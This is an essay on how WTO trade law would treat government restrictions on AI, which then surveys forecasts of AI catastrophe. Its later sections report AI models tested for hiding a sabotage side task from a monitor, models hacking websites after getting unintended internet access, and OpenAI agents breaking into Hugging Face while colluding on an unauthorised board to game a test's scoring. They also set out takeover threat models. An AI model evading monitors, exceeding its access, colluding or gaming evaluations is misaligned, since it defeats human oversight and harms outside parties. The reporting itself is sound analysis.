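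Schropp gives the example of assessors having to estimate how often apples from each kind of handler would end up near each group of plants. He thinks it safe to assume that no one had published anything on those particular combinations, so someone had to decide on the estimates.

Testimony from the panel's advisers also supports him. Dr Paulin, a fire blight specialist, said that there were no data for most of the steps in exposure and that he found it difficult to put a figure on "just human judgements". Dr Sgrillo suggested an upper limit of one in 100 trillion as more suitable for an event that nobody had reported. The absence of reports could not establish a figure that low, although biology might justify it. To rule out anything higher with 95% confidence, scientists would need to follow about 300 trillion infested apples without seeing a single transfer, which would take two million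 years at 150 million apples a year.

The Appellate Body's reasoning supports the opposite view. It agreed that panels are not suited to scientific research and must not replace an assessor's judgement with their own. But a panel must be able to check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, which it can do only by examining the reasoning. Australia's overall estimate of risk was the product of the individual steps, with no separate reasoning behind it, so a panel unable to review those steps would have had almost nothing to review.

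The Appellate Body has the better argument on the facts of this case. A reviewer can see, without taking a view on fire blight, that an event that will almost certainly not happen cannot also happen 72 times a year. The assumption about orchards concerned something for which there was evidence. Neither that assumption nor the contradictory estimate was the kind of subjective choice that Schropp wants to protect. If calling a number "expert judgement" put it beyond review, governments would have a reason to use judgement wherever the data were inconvenient.

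His objection still has force where an assessor has explained everything that can be explained. Two careful specialists with the same data may give estimates that differ by a factor of ten, without either being able to say why. The Appellate Body did not explain how much documentation is enough then. A sensible panel would accept an honest record of the disagreement without requiring the specialists to justify their exact figures.

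Australia also argued that the panel should have considered how serious each flaw was. It relied on the compliance panel in the salmon dispute, which had overlooked some flaws because it still had reasonable confidence in the assessment as a whole. The Appellate Body replied that this had never been a general rule. A panel need not show that any single flaw is fatal if the flaws are serious enough together. But a clearer ranking of the flaws would have helped future assessors, since an error that changes the answer by a factor of 100 matters far more than one that changes it by a few per cent.

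### Rejecting an assessment does not show that a product is safe

Australia also had to consider how well its safeguards would work, and its treatment of the midge shows how assessors can do this with numbers. Inspectors would examine a sample from each batch of apples, and if they found midges, the exporter would have to treat the batch. Australia first considered a sample of 600 apples. If 0.17% of the apples in a batch are infested, the chance that a random sample of 600 contains none of them is:

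(1 − 0.0017)^600 ≈ 0.36

About a third of such batches would therefore pass untreated. About 0.06% of imported apples would be infested (0.36 × 0.17%), which Australia considered too many. With a sample of 3,000, the chance of missing the midges falls to about 0.6%. Australia included the larger sample among its options.

The statistics were sound, but the panel found that Australia had neglected the midge's biology. Adult midges live only briefly and emerge over a long period, so those that arrive in a shipment may never meet a mate. Australia had also not properly considered the parasites that kill the midge, the climate it needs or how traders would distribute the apples, so its assessment of the midge failed as well.

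New Zealand argued that milder measures would be enough: inspecting a sample of 600 apples for the midge and, for fire blight, admitting only ripe apples without symptoms. The panel agreed and found a breach of Article 5.6, which forbids measures more restrictive than necessary. The Appellate Body reversed that finding, explaining that Articles 5.1 and 5.6 impose separate duties, so breaching one does not imply breaching the other. It then tried to decide for itself whether the milder measures would meet Australia's chosen level of protection, but could not.

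This was right in principle, because showing that Australia had overestimated a risk does not show how large the risk is, or that a particular alternative would reduce it enough. A complaining government also needs evidence about the alternative.

The Dispute Settlement Body adopted both reports on 17 December 2010 (University of Reading, 2010). Australia then produced a new draft assessment in less than six months, according to Schropp. The draft concluded that New Zealand's normal commercial practices kept the risk from all three pests within Australia's chosen level, so Australia needed no additional quarantine measures. The ban ended in 2011 after ninety years (Lewis, 2011, *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years*). Australia had also produced a better assessment after the salmon dispute, but it had used that one to keep most of its restrictions.

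### Later disputes: no assessment, or a poor one

Several governments have lost WTO disputes since 2010 because they had no risk assessment to defend. The United States lost to China in 2010 over a law that stopped officials from spending money on admitting Chinese poultry. India lost to the United States in 2015 over its restrictions on poultry products from countries with bird flu. It had relied on the international animal health code instead of its own assessment, but its rules were stricter than the code. Russia lost to the European Union in 2017 over its African swine fever ban on live pigs and pork from the whole Union. These rulings give little guidance on how to evaluate likelihood, because none of the three governments had evaluated it.

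Costa Rica did have a risk assessment. In 2015 it stopped importing Mexican avocados because of avocado sunblotch viroid, an infectious agent that causes disease in avocado trees. *Costa Rica*, a note by the law firm TPM, explains that the disease affects trees grown from the seeds of infected fruit. People usually eat imported avocados and throw the seeds away, so the likelihood of the viroid becoming established depends partly on how often people grow trees from the seeds.

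The WTO panel report *Costa Rica – Measures Concerning the Importation of Fresh Avocados from Mexico* (2022) found that Costa Rica had not based its rules on a risk assessment that met Article 5.1. Costa Rica had failed to take into account available scientific evidence and the prevalence of the disease. It had also left out the economic factors in Article 5.3, including lost production, the cost of eradication and the cost-effectiveness of other measures.

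The panel used the two-part review from Australia's apple dispute. It examined Costa Rica's scientific sources and then its reasoning, and found that several of the sources did not count as legitimate science. A government's freedom to rely on minority opinion therefore has limits.

The panel also held that Costa Rica discriminated arbitrarily by guarding against infected imports while tolerating a similar risk from its own avocados. Costa Rica had maintained that the viroid was absent from its territory, but the panel found that domestic avocados were likely to carry it. That matters for assessing likelihood, because if a disease is already present, the chance that the country will have it is close to one. An assessor then has to work out how much more of it imports would bring.

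Mexico won on most points but failed to show that the rules were more restrictive than necessary under Article 5.6. As in the apple dispute, the defects in the assessment did not prove that a milder measure would be enough. Reuters' *WTO panel largely backs Mexico in row with Costa Rica over avocados* reported that Costa Rica accepted the ruling. Costa Rica later lifted the restriction, according to FreshPlaza's *Mexican avocados Costa Rica lifts restrictions on the fruit after seven years*.

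### The rulings without an Appellate Body

The avocado panel followed the Appellate Body's approach when the Appellate Body no longer had any members. As of December 2026 it still has none, so no government can get an ordinary appeal heard.

This has not cancelled the earlier rulings. The Dispute Settlement Body adopted the reports on hormones, salmon and apples, and those reports settled the disputes between the governments involved. In later disputes they are only persuasive, though in practice they have had considerable influence. A panel has good reason to follow a detailed interpretation that governments have relied on for years, and a government preparing a risk assessment would be unwise to ignore it.

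A government that has not agreed to arbitration can now block a panel's decision by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. Costa Rica chose to comply with the avocado ruling, but a government under heavier pressure from its farmers might not.

The Appellate Body never decided how much explanation an expert's estimate needs when data are lacking, or how a panel should recognise legitimate science in a young field. Two panels could answer these questions differently. Arbitrators could resolve the disagreement for governments that have accepted their authority, but no standing body can now resolve it for all WTO members.

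## Which trade rules would govern a restriction on AI systems

The duty to evaluate likelihood applies only to measures with a purpose listed in paragraph 1 of Annex A to the SPS Agreement. The government must be trying to protect, within its own territory:

- animals or plants from pests, diseases, or organisms that carry or cause disease;
- people or animals from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms in food, drink or feed;
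- people from pests, or from diseases carried by animals, plants or their products;
- the country from any other damage that pests cause.

A government that restricts an AI model because the model might escape human control, or help a terrorist build a weapon, has none of these purposes. The model would not count as a "pest" either. The *EC–Biotech* panel read that word widely enough to cover unwanted genetically modified crops, but still took it to mean an animal or a plant. That excludes even a program that copies itself from server to server.

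A restriction meant to stop people from using a model to design a crop disease would come closest to falling under the SPS Agreement. A complaining government could argue that the restriction's purpose is to protect plants from a disease-causing organism. If a panel agreed, the restricting government would have to evaluate the likelihood of that disease, as Australia had to for fire blight. The argument would not extend to human extinction through loss of control. It also would not cover an engineered virus that passes from person to person, because the agreement's list of risks includes human diseases only when they come from animals, plants, pests or food.

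Other WTO agreements would therefore apply, and which one depends on what the government does. It might test AI products before sale, ban imports from countries with weak AI regulation, or stop its own companies from serving foreigners.

### Safety tests before sale

A rule that products containing advanced AI must pass a safety test would probably fall under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement). It covers mandatory requirements for the characteristics of goods and the procedures for checking compliance, but excludes SPS measures. Under Article 2.2, such a requirement may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, "taking account of the risks non-fulfilment would create". The listed objectives include national security and the protection of human health or safety, and the list is open-ended, so preventing an AI catastrophe would easily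 qualify.

Article 2.2 also lists factors for assessing the risks: available scientific and technical information, related processing technology, and the product's intended uses. This list is open-ended too and does not mention likelihood.

Unlike Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement, the TBT Agreement does not require a government to base its rule on a risk assessment, although the government must explain its justification if another member asks. The complaining government has to prove that the rule is stricter than necessary. In *US–Tuna II* (2012), a dispute about "dolphin-safe" labels, the Appellate Body told panels to weigh how far a rule achieves its objective, how much it restricts trade, the nature of the risks, and the gravity of the consequences if the objective is not met. Panels therefore consider severity directly, which partly meets Scott's complaint about the hormones ruling. Showing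 only a mere possibility of harm would not by itself breach the TBT Agreement.

Likelihood still matters once the complaining government proposes a milder rule. Suppose the required test takes six months and catches 99% of dangerous models, while a one-month test would catch 98%. The longer test stops one more of every hundred dangerous models. That is one in every 1,000 models tested if one model in ten is dangerous, but one in every 100 million if only one in a million is. A panel could hardly decide whether the extra five months are necessary without some idea of which rate is closer to the truth, though a grave enough danger might justify them even at the lower rate.

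Only mandatory rules count as technical regulations, which could exclude the American system of pre-release review. A June 2026 executive order lets developers give the government up to 30 days to assess a new frontier model but bars officials from making this compulsory, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the resulting framework "voluntary" in name only. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says nobody outside knows which models it covers. A foreign developer that felt compelled to take part could use an argument the United States has made to China, that a supposedly voluntary standard for vehicle cybersecurity was in practice mandatory (Lachmann 2025, *Technical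 Dialogue or Political Statements?*).

### What governments have said in the technical barriers committee

WTO members discuss each other's product rules in the TBT Committee, often before the rules take effect. Lachmann counts 47 concerns raised there up to the summer of 2025 about the intangible side of digital products. China, the European Union or the United States was involved in all but one of them.

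China's objection to the EU's AI Act is the main one about AI. The EU notified the committee of its draft in November 2021, listing the protection of human health or safety among its aims. China initially made eight points, including that the definition of an AI system was too broad and that regulators should not be given access to source code. The EU replied that its definition overlapped with one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the final law kept a broad definition. Lachmann concludes that the EU explained its law to others but adopted little from them.

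These objections from China concerned what the law covered and what it required of companies, and they do not depend on how likely AI is to do harm. The committee's record therefore gives little indication of what evidence of risk other governments would expect for a much stricter AI rule.

In an earlier exchange, India argued that the TBT Agreement did not apply to its telecommunications rules because their purpose was national security. The United States pointed out that Article 2.2 lists national security among the legitimate objectives. On that reading, a government that invokes security still has to show, if challenged, that its rule is no stricter than necessary.

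The WTO's Technical Barriers to Trade Committee held a session on standards for AI and other emerging technologies in November 2025. At its 100th meeting a year later, the committee discussed 79 trade concerns and held sessions on data standards and 3D printing, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). The committee cannot rule on these concerns, so a government that wants a ruling has to bring a dispute.

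### A ban on imports from uncertified countries

In 2023, governance researchers led by Robert Trager proposed an international body that would certify countries that regulate AI safely enough. Participating countries would refuse goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries.

An import ban that depends on the exporting country's regulation, not on any characteristic of the product, would probably not be a technical regulation. But it would conflict with the GATT rules against import bans and discrimination between trading partners. The government imposing the ban would have to defend it under an exception, such as Article XX(b), which covers measures necessary to protect health, and would bear the burden of proof.

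The leading case is *EC–Asbestos* (2001), in which Canada challenged a French ban on asbestos. Canada argued that the panel should have quantified the risk instead of relying on what Canada called the "hypotheses" of the French authorities. The WTO Appellate Body answered that Article XX(b), like the SPS Agreement, does not require anyone to quantify a risk, which "may be evaluated either in quantitative or qualitative terms". It considered it sufficient that the panel had found that asbestos causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, and that scientists had identified no safe level of exposure for either.

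The Appellate Body also held that a government may rely on respected minority science under Article XX(b), as it had accepted in the hormones ruling, and added that a panel need not follow the weight of the evidence. This would help a government that sided with the more worried AI researchers. But France had not needed to rely on a minority view, because all four scientists advising the panel agreed that asbestos was a risk to health, and international bodies had recognised it as a carcinogen since 1977. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on a danger whose existence scientists dispute.

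Article XX(b) does not define risk assessment, so the Appellate Body had no phrase like "the evaluation of the likelihood" to interpret. A government does not need to have produced a particular kind of document before acting, but it must persuade the panel that the risk exists, and the panel weighs the evidence itself. In an SPS dispute, the panel may only review the government's assessment. A government with a respectable but contested theory of AI risk might therefore find the SPS review easier to pass.

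The government would also have to show that its ban was necessary, which is easier when the threatened harm is severe. The Appellate Body said that the more vital the interest at stake, the easier it is to accept a measure as necessary, and that protecting life is important "in the highest degree". France wanted to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease, so Canada could not insist on "controlled use", which would have left workers exposed. A government that will accept no risk of human extinction could make a similar argument against any milder rule that left some risk.

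An import ban might not reduce the risk at all. France's asbestos ban reduced its people's exposure to the fibres, but an AI system that escaped control in an uncertified country could harm people in countries that had never bought anything made with it. Refusing imports would protect those people only by pressing the uncertified country to regulate. In *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007), the Appellate Body accepted that a measure's benefits may take years to appear. A government can show them in advance with numerical projections, or with qualitative reasoning from tested hypotheses supported by evidence. To defend an AI import ban, it would need evidence that losing exports would change the other country's policy and that the new policy would make a catastrophe less likely.

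Discrimination would be another problem, because Article XX does not protect measures that discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In *US–Shrimp* (1998), the Appellate Body objected that the ban excluded shrimp caught by the same methods that American boats used. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that let other countries qualify with different programmes of comparable effectiveness. An AI ban would be easier to defend if a careful developer in an uncertified country could qualify on its own record, or if countries could meet the standard in their own way. A government would have a much weaker case if it let its own developers skip the safeguards it required of foreign ones.

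### AI supplied online

Many customers use AI by sending a request to a server abroad and getting an answer, without ever receiving a copy of the system. This looks more like a service than a good. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (Benifei 2026), a paper for a parliamentary conference on the WTO, describes AI as affecting trade in goods, services and data flows. A ban covering both robots and online chatbots could therefore fall under two agreements.

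The General Agreement on Trade in Services forbids discrimination between suppliers from different foreign countries, but a member has to open a market to them only in sectors where it has promised to do so. A member that has made no promise covering AI services can usually keep out all foreign suppliers without any evidence of risk. If it has made one, a complete ban on online supply may break the promise, since the Appellate Body treated an American ban on remote betting as a quota of zero in *US–Gambling* (2005).

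The agreement has an exception for measures necessary to protect life or health, worded like Article XX(b), so a panel would probably look to *EC–Asbestos*. Another exception covers public order, but only where there is "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. That phrase requires more than a mere possibility, since a threat that might not exist is hard to call genuine, but it does not require a government to evaluate how probable the threat is.

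No panel has applied these rules to AI, but governments already argue about restrictions based on where technology comes from. In June 2026 China complained in the services council that a revised EU Cybersecurity Act would single out countries on the basis of "non-technical risks" (Kanth 2026, *WTO: China slams EU's revised Cybersecurity Act*). Freight News also lists the proposed act among new concerns in the goods council. A ban on AI from uncertified countries would invite the same complaint unless the certifiers examined how developers build and test their systems.

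### Export controls and the security exceptions

On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those who lived in America or worked for the company, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not filter users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody 2026).

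The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, the order cited national security authorities and officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safety controls. Anthropic considered these bypasses minor and common to other models. The White House called the ban "a last resort" prompted by a credible partner, while Anthropic said it had received a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details, according to CEPA. Outsiders could not tell how likely the government thought misuse was, or whether it had made an estimate.

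WTO rules may not have covered the order at all. GATT restricts export bans as well as import bans, but only for goods. The services agreement mainly protects foreign suppliers, and the people who lost access were customers. American law has a similar classification problem, since access to a model may not count as an export when the outputs do not exist yet, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. GATT applies more clearly to export controls on the chips and servers that run AI. China's ambassador said at a WTO seminar in June that unilateral controls threaten the supply of such equipment, according to a Xinhua report by Jiao (2026).

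Even if GATT applied, the United States would invoke Article XXI. That article lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in circumstances that include dealings in nuclear materials, supplies for the military, and war or another "emergency in international relations". The services agreement has a similar exception. The United States maintains that a panel cannot review a government's decision to rely on such an exception.

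Panels have disagreed about how to review security claims. In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), a dispute with Ukraine, the panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed and found that one did. It then asked only whether Russia's restrictions were plausible as a way to protect its security. A panel that followed this approach would not ask how likely the feared harm was, and a government could justify its restriction with much less evidence than under Article XX(b).

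A measure can still fail the plausibility test. In 2020 another panel found no plausible connection between Saudi Arabia's security interests and its failure to prosecute a television piracy operation. The American order might have raised similar doubts, because the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber capabilities, according to Lawfare.

The emergency requirement could matter more for AI. In 2022, panels rejected the United States' defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because the global glut it cited was not grave enough to be an emergency in international relations. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. A government that restricted AI during a military crisis with a rival could probably meet the requirement. A government that feared developers anywhere might lose control of their systems would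 find it harder, since that danger can exist while governments are on good terms. It might have to rely on Article XX(b) instead and persuade a panel that the risk was real.

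## 2022 to 2026: what has been said about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe

France could point to decades of asbestos disease when it defended its ban. A government arguing to a panel that AI might cause a catastrophe would have no past AI catastrophe to cite, so it would have to submit forecasts, structured arguments and records of how AI systems behave. People often misquote the forecasts because "AI risk" can mean human extinction, permanent loss of human control, the death of hundreds of millions of people, or $100 billion in losses, and a probability for one of these is a poor guide to the others.

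### The 2022 tournament and the 2023 survey

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

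The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 3%. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2% for superforecasters and 12% for specialists. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

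On 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given a 21.4% probability to the score that language models went on to achieve on a mathematics test, and the superforecasters had given it 9.3%. For a test of general knowledge, the experts had said 25% and the superforecasters 7.2%.

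The two groups were equally accurate over three years, but that does not show which is right about 2100. The superforecasters, who gave lower estimates of risk, were also more surprised by AI's progress. If they thought AI was safe partly because they expected it to improve slowly, their extinction estimate is probably too low, though nobody can say by how much.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Those asked about extinction each received one of three questions. The broadest concerned the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority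 gave very high figures.

A second group of researchers estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcomes. That is only one of the ways AI could cause them, so its probability cannot be higher, but the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broad question. No individual gave inconsistent answers, since different researchers answered the two questions, but the result suggests that naming a mechanism makes an outcome seem more likely. A third group answered the broad question for the next 100 years only, and its median was 5%, the same as with no time limit.

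The choice of respondents matters even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) describes a survey in which people attending a talk on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the broad question. Their average estimate before the talk was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years later, when AI was far more capable.

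### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the lesser of the tournament's two outcomes. That would be over 800 million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports these medians for the experts:

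| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Neither row is an overall estimate. To get one, a reader has to decide how likely each scenario is. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and treats everything else as slow, would arrive at roughly this figure for 2100:

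0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%

Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster AI progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity could die.

The panel may be underestimating the speed of progress again. A month earlier, its experts had predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), one model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The risk survey also closed a month before AI agents broke into another company's systems in July.

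A second large exercise used a much lower threshold and produced much higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy, all within five years. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm if organisations carried on as before at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

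Nobody should add these figures up. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and the rest at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be:

1 − 0.9^18 × 0.95^6 ≈ 0.89

But the categories overlap. A pandemic engineered with the help of AI would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

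The Delphi figures also look high beside the standing panel's answer to a more comparable question. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave more than that to a single category of risk, although their threshold for deaths was a million instead of 50. Both used the same financial threshold, which may explain some of the overlap. The Delphi study also reported averages, and a few very high answers raise an average more than a median.

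### Individual estimates

Paul Christiano made the most prominent recent estimate in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, when he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his estimate is for loss of control, not extinction.

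A week later he gave numbers in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said takeover within the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year if they did not slow down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the risk of takeover within three years near 50% if the companies take no proactive steps.

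These numbers can be checked against each other. Suppose that a takeover within the year would require superintelligence. Then:

P(takeover) = P(superintelligence) × P(takeover, given superintelligence)

Assuming developers go at full speed, Christiano puts the first factor at about a third and the product significantly above 10%, so he must put the second factor well above 30%. This fits Patel's (2026) summary of his view in *Paul Christiano*, that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. A critic can dispute either factor by arguing that superintelligence is further off or would be easier to control.

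*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano cited evidence for the first factor, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He spoke as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. The second factor rests on his judgement about systems that do not exist yet.

Other specialists give very different probabilities. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers it effectively zero. Both figures are usually quoted without a date. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts to find out why they disagree. He found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Many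 of the experts knew little about the central ideas in AI safety research. This weakens the case for treating the average of AI researchers' estimates as an informed one, but it does not show that those who know the safety arguments are right, since people who already find the arguments convincing are more likely to study them.

### Multiplying the premises

A structured argument makes an estimate easier to inspect. The best-known example is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last two columns below give invented probabilities for a sceptical reader and a worried one.

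| Premise | Carlsmith | Sceptic | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI that plans, understands its situation and has advanced skills | 65% | 50% | 90% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20% | 70% |
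| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **0.5%** | **30%** |

The two invented readers differ by at most a factor of 3.5 on any single premise, but their results differ by a factor of 56. Neither holds an extreme view. Carlsmith soon raised his own overall estimate to more than 10%.

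The table also shows which disagreements affect the result most. AI has improved much faster since 2022 than most forecasters expected, so a reader today might treat the first premise as certain. That alone raises Carlsmith's result only from 5% to 8%. The third and fifth premises, about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could stop unsafe ones, could change the result far more, but they have the least direct evidence.

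Splitting an argument into many steps can make the estimated probability too low, because people find it hard to assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge a later one. For example, if developers had already released AI systems that did a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, that would be strong evidence that their precautions did not work, and the estimated chance of losing control altogether should rise. Carlsmith's argument also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as a terrorist using AI to make a virus. But a vivid story can make every step seem more likely than it is, as the higher answers to the survey question about loss of control suggest.

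*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a shorter chain of four probabilities and assigns them values for several contrasting views. One row represents the view, associated with LeCun, that people won't build unfriendly AI, and it comes to 0.01%. The paper stresses that the four inputs are its own illustrations, not figures from the people it quotes. Such a model shows what someone would have to believe to reach a given total, but it adds no evidence for the inputs.

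### What Anthropic has told the public

AI companies know more about their models than outside forecasters do, and Anthropic has published unusually detailed assessments. These cover particular models, not AI in general, and express likelihood in words.

In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) considered whether its model Claude Opus 4 might contribute significantly to a later catastrophe through its own misaligned actions (roughly, actions contrary to what its developers intended). Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". It declined to give a number, explaining that the pathways were too poorly understood for its staff to agree on a precise probability.

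It gave three main reasons: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide what it was doing, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. To test the second claim, Anthropic gave the model a harmless main task and a harmful side task to complete without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 reasoned at length before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic admitted that better prompting might have brought out more skill.

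The staff then examined nine pathways to catastrophe, such as the model copying itself to outside computers or planting flaws in code to help its successors. They warned that the risk might rise substantially if any of their grounds for reassurance weakened. The first has since weakened a great deal, because models can now complete tasks that take people hours. In February 2026 Anthropic nevertheless gave the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating, "very low but not negligible".

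METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI, has reviewed several of these assessments. It was most critical of another part of Anthropic's February 2026 work, which argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". This criticises the argument but does not amount to a higher estimate of the risk. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

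On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its document on the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described the alignment risk as "low" where the main text had "very low". In August it published a new assessment covering Mythos 5 and a stronger internal system called Model 2, and rated the risk from misalignment as "low". It attributed the higher rating to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

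Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from that August comes closest to a quantitative model of how AI might cause a catastrophe, although it is mostly in words. It separates misalignment that Anthropic already knows about from two unknown kinds, one that affects a model's behaviour broadly and one that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind:

expected harm = P(it exists) × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

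Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had the broad kind without its knowledge, and only "somewhat likely" that it could limit the damage if they did. So most of the reassurance comes from the first judgment. That judgment depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, since otherwise the absence of warning signs would be weak evidence. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 would calculate fifty times as much expected harm as one who takes it to mean 1 in 1,000.

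The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through these claims one by one. He accepted that the broad kind was probably absent but doubted that Anthropic would notice if it were wrong. His best evidence is that one of Anthropic's tests had unintentionally given its models open access to the internet 141,006 times. The models hacked real websites three of those times, and Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to check its records. Mowshowitz also objected that ruling out eight listed pathways does not rule out others. He agreed with the final rating of "low" because Anthropic had chosen it over "very low" to allow for errors in its reasoning.

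METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a limited check, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but METR states that Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusions changed. METR has also started to look beyond a single company, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally.

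### What AI agents have already done

The incidents that worried Anthropic are the most concrete evidence available. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which METR published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

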